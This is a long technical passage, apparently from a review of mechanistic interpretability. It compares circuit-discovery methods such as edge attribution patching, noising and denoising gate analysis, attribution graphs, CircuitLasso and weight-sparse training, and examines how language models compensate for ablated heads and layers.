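Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this extra computation by applying attribution patching to connections. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates a connection's effect on the task score by multiplying the change in the vector the sender passes along it by the gradient of the score with respect to that vector in the clean run. EAP needs no more forward and backward passes than attribution patching of whole components. The researcher averages the estimates over prompts and keeps the connections with the largest absolute values.

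Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, a greedy search that tests connections one at a time and permanently removes those with little effect. EAP was better overall at recovering circuits that researchers had previously found by hand, although ACDC did better on one of the three tasks. But EAP's estimates matched exact patching poorly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. Syed and colleagues therefore suggest using EAP to discard most connections and ACDC to test the rest. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, reports that researchers often combine a fast ranking with targeted interventions in this way.

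EAP fails when the gradient is zero in the clean run. Suppose two heads each send a signal of 1 to a component that outputs their sum, up to a maximum of 1. With both signals present, the sum is 2, so a small change to either signal doesn't change the output, and EAP gives both connections a score of zero.

EAP-IG, a variant that uses integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean runs. With five steps, the sum in this example is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so each connection scores 0.4. This works because both signals rise together. If one rose from 0 to 1 while the other stayed at 1, the sum would never fall below 1, and the average gradient would still be zero.

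### Benchmark results

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on the same tasks and models. It builds circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of a model's connections and measures the faithfulness of each. A method's score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness across these sizes, so 0 is best. MIB also tests whether each method can recover the connections of a circuit deliberately trained into a model. The table gives the AUC for that test, where higher is better.

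| Method | Known circuit (AUC) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
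| EAP-IG (inputs version) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run |

Methods that score connections did much better than methods that score whole components. Part of this gap arises because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing connections when it measures circuit size. Still, on the science questions, circuits made of whole components were barely better than random ones.

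Exact patching was the best method for IOI in GPT-2 small but did much worse than EAP in Qwen2.5-0.5B and on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. They also point out that it measures each connection separately, so it may not predict what happens when many connections are removed together. Measuring individual effects more accurately therefore doesn't guarantee a better circuit.

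These comparisons are limited evidence about frontier models because the largest model tested has 8 billion parameters, and exact patching was feasible only in the smaller models. The main scores also measure only faithfulness, so they can't detect a missing redundant path.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains which paths a search will miss by classifying how a component can combine its inputs. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The table shows the outputs of a toy model with two heads feeding one component. Each head sends a signal of 1, except in the ADDER gate, where the second head sends 1.5.

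| Gate | Both signals | First only | Second only | Neither | Loss from corrupting the first in a clean run | Gain from restoring the first in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Corrupting one input in a clean run (noising) misses the OR gate, because the other input is enough to produce the output. Restoring one input in a corrupted run (denoising) finds the OR gate but misses the AND gate, because the other input is still corrupted. A researcher therefore needs both methods.

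Denoising can also find redundancy that testing pairs of heads would miss. If any one of three heads can supply a signal, restoring just one of them in a corrupted run recovers the signal, so each head shows an effect by itself.

Most circuit searches use only noising. On the toy OR gate, ACDC discards whichever input it tests first and keeps the other, which is then essential, so its result depends on the search order. EdgePruning, which trains a mask to select connections, also keeps only one input, and the choice depends on the mask's starting values. EAP finds neither input. Chen and colleagues did not test EAP-IG, which can detect the OR gate when both signals rise together.

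#### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues run each search once with noising and once with denoising, then combine the results. They classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do. The two searches should produce circuits with about the same number of connections. If the denoising circuit is much smaller, it leaves out many ADDER connections, which then get misclassified as AND connections.

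They tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning, using three tasks: IOI, choosing later years, and grammatical agreement. In circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections, removing a circuit found by the combined method damaged the model noticeably more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The gain was largest for EAP. This is evidence that the combined method finds more complete circuits, but the test is easier than the one Wang and colleagues proposed, because it removes only the whole circuit and not every possible part of it.

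The combined method also made the circuits more consistent across random seeds. On average, two IOI circuits of 1,000 connections disagreed on about 90 fewer connections with EdgePruning, 22 fewer with ACDC and 5 fewer with EAP, which are modest gains for circuits of that size. Faithfulness was about the same as with noising alone, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

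The share of each gate type depended heavily on the search method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, EAP found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning found mostly ADDER connections. We therefore can't use these shares to measure how redundant GPT-2 small is. But the gates do seem to correspond to something real. In the IOI circuits from ACDC, OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions, such as duplicate token heads and previous token heads feeding an induction head.

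#### What both runs can miss

The analysis by Chen and colleagues assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. If gates feed into other gates, testing connections one at a time in both directions can still fail. Suppose a component needs signals from head C and from either A or B. Corrupting A in a clean run has no effect because B still supplies its signal. Restoring A in a corrupted run has no effect because C's signal is still missing. Neither test detects A, and both miss B for the same reasons.

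Denoising also misses silent backups, because it restores what a head did in the clean run, and a silent backup did nothing there. To find one, the researcher has to remove the working path first and search again. Conditional co-ablation does this for heads, and researchers can do the same with connections.

### Searching for a replacement circuit

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) ran this experiment in four models to study how they predict whether the next noun will be a person or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" suggests a person, such as a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" suggests a thing, such as a light. They scored the models by the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of more than 400 nouns for things.

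They used EAP-IG to rank the connections and chose a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. They then removed the circuit and ran the same search on the remaining connections. In a second version, they removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections.

| Model | Connections in circuit | Faithfulness of circuit | Best replacement after removing circuit | Best replacement after removing 20 connections |
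|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 86.2% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 92.1% | 0.02% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 87.9% | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 85.6% | 0.003% | 1.6% |

This is good evidence that models don't have a backup for everything they do. GPT-2 small can still do IOI without its name movers, but removing 20 connections eliminated almost all of its preference on the animacy task. The three larger models were no more robust. Removing other sets of 20 highly ranked connections did much less damage, leaving faithfulness at 58% or higher.

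Punzo and colleagues caution that a backup could still exist, either spread over many more connections or detectable only with a different measure or different prompts. Their ablation results are partial evidence against the first possibility. When they corrupted the top 20 connections and left the rest of the model intact, faithfulness was only 1.4% to 5.6%. If a diffuse backup had taken over, faithfulness should have been higher, even if EAP-IG could not identify the backup's parts.

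A more serious concern is that the circuits do poorly on different prompts. When Punzo and colleagues used sentences from another dataset, with proper names as the possible answers, the original circuits alone were right only 5% to 52% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models. The models therefore use other connections to distinguish people from things in other settings, so removing the circuit may not remove the ability altogether.

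The location of the removed connections may also explain why nothing replaced them. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, whose output later layers use. Corrupting it makes that layer process "blinded" instead of "examined", so later components receive evidence for the wrong answer, and even a working backup might give that answer. In the IOI experiment, by contrast, the removed name movers were near the end of the model, and the backups could still read the correct names.

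The animacy circuits also relied mainly on MLPs, so the fact that nothing replaced them is only weak evidence about redundancy among attention heads. A more direct test of backup would leave early processing intact and remove only the later connections that write the preference to the output. If other components then restored the preference, the original result would reflect an early bottleneck rather than a general lack of backup.

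## Using learned features instead of heads

Path patching shows where a head sends information, but it still describes the model in terms of heads. That description is poor if one head does several unrelated jobs or several heads share one job. Researchers can instead describe the model in terms of features, which are directions learned from its activations. Each feature tends to represent one recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or a grammatical role. Researchers then trace how features affect each other, and heads matter because they carry information between features.

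### Heads with several jobs

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of one attention head with several behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Earlier work had found that this head, in an early layer, helps track the width of a line of text by attending from each newline to the previous one. On a broad sample of text, Luger and colleagues saw that it also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three behaviours.

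Ablating this head removes all three behaviours, but a test of line width would measure only one of them. The head could also have a backup for one behaviour and none for the others, so calling the whole head redundant would be misleading.

Sometimes a head that seems to do several jobs is doing one general job. Researchers already knew that another head in the same model selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but it also helps with sentiment classification and dialogue. In each case, it seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour, though they haven't surveyed the head systematically.

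There is less evidence for the opposite problem, a job that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. The name movers in GPT-2 small share a job, but each makes sense by itself. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread across heads in a way that studying one head at a time would miss, but they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

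A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features. It converts an activation vector h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

σ is a nonlinear function that sets weak activations to zero, and training determines the matrices W and the constants b. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty for using many features at once. Many of the resulting features each respond to a single concept.

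A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later layers.

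A cross-layer transcoder can combine repeated work into one feature. To complete the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the model amplifies Copenhagen features over many layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the explanation contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in the first layer. The result is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it conceals how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other across layers.

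### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features produced one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues run the model and record its attention patterns and the scaling factors it applies to the residual stream. They then replace the MLPs with transcoder features, hold the recorded values fixed, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The modified model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is linear.

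The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likely output tokens. The link from a source s to a target t has the value

link = a_s × w

where a_s is the source's activation and w is how strongly each unit of it affects the target. The links into a feature add up to the input that determines whether the feature is active. The full graph can have millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and links with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

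In one example, an 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph shows two main routes. Features for "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, while features for Michael Jordan promote basketball. Suppressing either group in the original model strongly affected the answer but affected the other group less, as expected if the routes are parallel.

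Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have since published replications and extensions of this work with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode.

### How active duplicates and silent backups appear

The weight w is a sum over every route from the source to the target through attention heads and the residual stream. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write out the part carried by the heads of a single layer:

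Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h

The sum runs over the heads h, and each term is one head's contribution to the link. The activations of the source and target are a_s and a_t, and their directions are v_s and v_t. The matrices V_h and O_h determine what the head copies and writes, and attention_h is its attention from the target's position to the source's.

Active duplicates can't mask each other because their contributions add up. Suppose all five heads in the invented model from earlier read the same source feature.

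| Head | Role | Change in logit if removed | Contribution to the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | 0 |
| B | Active duplicate of C | 0 | 1 |
| C | Active duplicate of B | 0 | 1 |
| D | Working head with a backup | 0 | 1 |
| E | Silent backup for D | 0 | 0 |

The link from the source to the logit is 3, and the neuron that responds when B and C are both active appears as a separate feature with a link of −1. Ablating the heads one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, but the graph includes the full contributions of B, C and D.

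However, a graph that shows only the total looks the same whether three heads contribute 1 each or one head contributes 3. Contributions with opposite signs also cancel, so a name mover and a negative name mover that read the same feature could produce a weak link even if both are very active. And a strong link doesn't mean any of the heads is necessary, since the model can lose D without any change in its output.

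If E, the silent backup, doesn't attend to the source on this prompt, its attention weight is zero, so its term in the sum is zero, just like the idle head's. Removing D won't reveal E either if the researcher holds attention fixed, because E can't start attending to the source.

Some backup heads, such as those in GPT-2 small, contribute a little even in the intact model. An attribution graph could show this small contribution, but not how much it grows when the name mover heads are removed.

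Like heads, features can matter while inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and suppressed by features for familiar people and topics. On a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are important to the outcome but missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They also suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which would extend the idea behind conditional co-ablation from heads to features.

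### Errors and failed explanations

The features only partly reproduce the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active on an average token, and its reconstruction error is 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active on average, and its error is 21.7%.

These errors accumulate across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the transcoder and left its errors uncorrected, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match may be better on easier text.

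Adding the errors back restores the model's output but doesn't explain what the errors contribute, because an error node affects other nodes but has no inputs of its own. In one example, a user asks for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show how the model recognised the request. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same group reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

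Even when the features match the model's output on a prompt, they may compute it differently. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the original model and to its feature-based version, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short chains of features are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

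Attribution graphs don't show why a head attends where it does, which is their most serious omission for anyone studying attention heads. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly links the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but leaves out the induction mechanism that found it. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

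### Explaining where heads attend

Kamath and colleagues address this gap by expressing attention scores in terms of features. Before the softmax, a head's score depends on the vector x_q at the position it attends from, the vector x_k at the position it might attend to, and the head's combined query-key matrix W_QK:

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. For a feature with activation a_i and direction f_i at the first position, and one with activation a_j and direction f_j at the second, the contribution is

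a_i a_j × (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j)

Ranking the pairs by size shows which combinations make the head attend to a token. In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in these heads' keys, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

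The researcher also needs to know which heads carry each link. Between distant layers, information can pass through so many sequences of heads that calculating each one's contribution is impractical. Kamath and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so each link spans one layer. Several heads in that layer can carry the same link, but a chain of heads in different layers can't, so duplicate heads in different layers contribute to separate links. The researcher has to consider those links together. Links through MLPs are also no longer linear, so they may apply only to the prompt under study.

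A description that uses only features can leave out an essential part of the explanation, which is which heads carry them. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Broadly similar features on the word "banana" feed into both answers, and the main difference is in the heads that carry them. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Amplifying the output of a single head from either set was enough to change the answer, and amplifying several had a stronger effect.

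Positions compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation must also show why the head didn't attend to the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can find reasons for this by inspecting the attention scores by hand, but they have no automatic way to identify which reasons are important.

#### Learning features from attention layers

Another approach is to learn features by training a sparse autoencoder on an attention layer's output. The autoencoder can separate a single head's different functions, because the head usually writes in a different direction for each. It can also combine active duplicate heads within the layer into one feature if they write in the same direction. Removing one of these heads should weaken the feature without eliminating it, so researchers could use the feature's activation to detect a loss that the final output doesn't show.

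Luger and colleagues point out that this approach and two related ones, multi-token transcoders and Low-Rank Sparse Attention, give each feature a single output direction. A head that copies any token it finds has to write in many directions, so these methods split one copying behaviour into many features. They also leave the attention patterns hard to interpret.

Feature-based methods can still add detail to circuits researchers had already found. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) identifies features that heads use to communicate during IOI and traces redundant paths in GPT-2. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a head using rules of the form "when these two features appear in the text, this output feature becomes more (or less) likely."

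### Redundancy and repair among features

Replacing heads with features doesn't eliminate redundancy. Ameisen and colleagues often found several features with similar roles in one graph. For example, the word "Digital" activated three features that respond to it in different cases and contexts, and all three promoted the same later features. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders made the features more specific. Removing one feature can therefore be as uninformative as removing one head, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped related features by hand and intervened on the whole group.

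Even then, setting the features to zero often had too little effect to change the model's prediction, so the researchers had to set them to negative values. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism. Repair by other components would produce the same weak effect, and these experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether inactive components correct for the loss of a feature. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the changes in later features with what the graphs predicted. The average rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs identify the more influential features, but weak evidence about how much repair occurred. If other components restored 60% of every effect, the order of the effects would stay the same, and so the correlation would too. The ablations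 also held attention patterns fixed, so heads could not repair the loss by attending to a new position.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 through parallel routes. Some estimate the size of the sum, while another determines its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The other routes preserved the first digit but did not restore the last one, so these routes are not backups for each other. But the same caution applies here, because the experiment held attention fixed and a backup that depends on a change in attention couldn't have helped.

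When Kamath and colleagues let the other heads' attention patterns change, they had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". When they froze all of those patterns, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that heads in later layers compensate by attending to "Sally" when they otherwise wouldn't.

This evidence is valuable because it comes from a production model. Freezing the other heads should also stop some of the damage from spreading, which would weaken the intervention. The intervention became stronger instead, which suggests that compensation was the larger effect. But Kamath and colleagues mention the result only in a footnote about one example and leave a closer study for later.

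### CircuitLasso

Finding links between features with interventions is expensive because there are so many features. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a cheaper method called CircuitLasso. (This is a different Yin from the one who studied few-shot learning.) They run the model on many inputs, record the activations, and use regression to predict each later feature from earlier ones. For earlier features Z_i and later features Z_j, the method finds the matrix A that minimises

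‖Z_j − AᵀZ_i‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first term measures prediction error, and the second penalises large weights, so most entries of A become zero. The nonzero entries are the proposed links. CircuitLasso needs no ablations or gradients.

Yin and colleagues tested it on 16 small transformers with known circuits and on an IOI task. The circuits it found differed from the correct ones by 3.16 links on average, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16.3 seconds per task, about a third of the time EAP-IG needed. These tests used the models' own components, not learned features.

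They then traced features for grammatical acceptability through several layers of GPT-2 small. Some links followed a recognisable concept, such as words ending in "-self", from layer to layer. Others, such as one between hunger and "-self", probably reflected coincidences in the text. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects, because the regression is only a linear approximation of a nonlinear model.

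CircuitLasso is also poorly suited to finding redundancy. If two earlier features always have the same activation, the regression can predict a later feature equally well by giving all the weight to one or splitting it between them. The method may therefore omit an active duplicate, much as a greedy search can discard one input of an OR gate. It can't find a silent backup, because the backup is inactive in the intact model. Researchers could look for backups by running CircuitLasso again on activations recorded after an ablation, but each ablation would require new model runs and a new regression.

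### Training models with sparse weights

All these methods try to simplify a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead train models that are simpler from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many components.

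Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. One circuit chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. It has nine connections, and its main parts are two neurons and one attention head. The first neuron detects the opening quotation mark, the second records which type it is, and the head copies the type to the end of the string.

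Removing these circuits from the full models severely damaged performance, whereas removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small barely reduces its performance on IOI. This suggests that the sparse models have no complete backup for these tasks. Some redundancy remains, since Gao and colleagues had to merge a few duplicate components by hand in a circuit that counts brackets.

Understanding the bracket circuit led to a correct prediction about when the model would fail. The circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The sparse model did make more mistakes on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

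The main disadvantage of sparse models is the amount of compute needed to train them. Gao and colleagues consider these models unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities, and have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can interpret many of the nonzero weights individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

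Gao and colleagues therefore also try to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing model and back at every layer. The two models should then give similar outputs even when a computation switches between them partway through. The results are preliminary. The training also rewards the sparse model for matching the ordinary model when the ordinary model is intact, so it does little to make the sparse model copy a backup that is inactive in that state. The two models could match well in normal use and still respond very differently to ablation.

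### Model size and training cost

The methods have reached very different scales.

| Method | Largest model in the study | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Individual prompts |
| Attention explained through features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A few case studies |
| CircuitLasso across several layers | GPT-2 small | Grammatical acceptability |
| CircuitLasso at a single layer | Gemma 2 9B | Gender bias in predicting professions |
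| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Simple Python tasks |

Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which makes it hard to compare with the open models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate how long it would take to train cross-layer transcoders for two open models. Training 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Training 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours, or 18 times as long. A developer trains the transcoder once per model and can then trace any number of prompts, but would have to repeat the ablations for each behaviour to find silent backups.

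## Working with whole layers and directions

Researchers can study coarser units when feature methods require too many resources. They can remove a whole layer with all its heads, so that a duplicate head in the same layer can't compensate for the loss. Or they can ignore which heads produced a signal and study its direction in the residual stream, where the outputs of redundant heads add up.

### The Hydra effect

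In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether later layers compensate for the loss of a whole attention layer. Their model was a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of its most likely next token. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, a method called resample ablation.

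They then compared each layer's direct effect with the drop in the logit after its ablation. We would expect the drop to be at least as large, because the ablation also takes away information that later layers use. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before ablation)

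When a layer in the middle of the model was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the logit it had contributed, so ablating a layer that had added 1 lowered the logit by about 0.3. Some of the compensation came from other attention layers, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 greatly increased the contribution of attention layer 20 and barely changed the others. The rest of the compensation came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token and lowered it less after the ablation. When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the compensation came from these MLPs.

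The paper also reports that, for layer 23, the direct effect lost on a prompt accounts for 92% of the variation in compensation. This does not mean that later layers restored 92% of the loss.

Self-repair therefore still happens when a whole layer is removed. Removing a layer eliminates the duplicates inside it, but a backup can be in a later layer, as most of the documented backups for name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small are. The experiment also showed that self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout as the cause in GPT-2, but this Chinchilla model was trained without it.

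McGrath and colleagues measured only what layers add to the logits, so they couldn't tell whether layer 20 also replaced information that other components needed. They describe the layer level as "likely to be too coarse" to capture everything relevant.

### Compensation in later studies

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) looked for the Hydra effect in OLMo-1B, an open language model, and in models trained on artificial text. They set one layer's output to zero and measured how much the score for the correct token rose at later layers. The effect appeared in OLMo-1B and in models trained on hierarchically structured text, but not in a model trained on text where each token depends only on the few before it.

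They argue that hierarchical text gives several separate clues to the same underlying topic, so a model learns several ways to infer the topic and can still do so after losing one. The comparison supports this, although they report only the largest increase across all pairs of layers, which makes some effect easier to find. Their theory also predicts too much repair, because it implies that removing one of two ways to infer the topic should not lower the average logit at all, whereas McGrath and colleagues found that it still fell.

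Compensation may partly come from layers cancelling some of the previous layer's output, a tendency that is visible without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found it in five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, so if two outputs are equally long, the second cancels about 20% of the first.

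Patrawala and colleagues then multiplied one layer's output by a factor between 0 and 2 before the next layer read it. The larger the factor, the more the next layer opposed that output. When the factor was 0, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output instead, mainly in the earlier layers. They caution that a factor of 0 puts the model in an unnatural state and that a separate repair mechanism could be responsible for this behaviour. Opposition between neighbouring layers also can't explain all self-repair, because they did not find it in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented.

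*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, reports that performance often drops after researchers skip, repeat or swap layers, then recovers in later layers. But one model, TabPFN(2.5), typically did not recover from changes to early layers.

### What removing a layer can show

Removing layers one at a time shows at what depth a behaviour is vulnerable. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models generally kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy. Partly on this basis, they hypothesise that a model processes text in four overlapping stages: it combines tokens into words and names, builds up features, converts them into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens its choice.

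Models with more layers were more robust, but this does not by itself show that redundancy grows with size, because one layer is a smaller share of a deeper model. Removing five heads from models of different sizes has the same problem.

Removing a layer can also show whether it prepares information for later use. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten maths problems, and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. These outputs often changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second. The second-half layers were still about equally important for predicting the next token. But when they were skipped only at earlier positions in the text, predictions at later positions barely changed. The second half of the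 model therefore seems mainly to refine the current prediction.

This can be consistent with the Hydra effect, in which later layers respond strongly to an ablation, because the two studies measure different things. Csordás and colleagues measured the change in a layer's whole output vector, and a change that is small compared with that vector can still restore much of one token's logit.

#### Critical layers for maths

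Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in turn. Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, reduced accuracy on maths problems by 60 to 80%. On trivia questions, the worst removals reduced accuracy by only 10 to 30%. Largely the same layers remained critical after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and training on another model's answers.

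Nepal and colleagues conclude that maths, unlike factual recall, needs specialised layers. Answer length could also explain the difference. A maths solution takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil it, while a trivia answer is only a few words long. If removing a layer slightly damages every step, that layer could look critical only for maths. Testing the same layers on a long task without maths would help separate the two explanations.

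#### What a layer's total effect hides

Finding an important layer doesn't show what it computes, or even which of its heads help. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measured how often a model used a name as a shortcut to its answer. Blocking a marker token's attention to the name in layer 16 lowered this rate by 41.2 percentage points, more than blocking it in any other layer. But ablating all 16 heads of a layer at once lowered the rate by at least five points in only six layers, and layer 16 wasn't one of them. Layer 16 contains some of the heads that most strongly favour the name and some that most strongly work against it, so removing them together probably cancelled much of the effect.

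Results for one model may also not apply to another. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), factual recall depends mainly on early MLP layers in Llama 3.1 8B but on early attention layers in Llama 3.2 3B.

We also can't predict the effect of removing several layers together by adding up the effects of removing each one alone. *Accordion* (2026) studies a model that runs some layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by amounts that sum to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, while removing all three together raised it by 8.07 thousandths. As with heads, a sum well above the joint increase suggests that the layers depend on each other.

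### Checking for general damage

Removing a layer takes away much more than removing a head, so it is more likely to damage the model in general. The first layer is the extreme case. When Lad and colleagues deleted it, the models' next-token predictions became highly uncertain. Nepal and colleagues found that Llama couldn't write coherent text without either of its first two layers. As with Venkatesh's layer 0 ablations, we can learn little about a particular task from a low score on it after such a removal.

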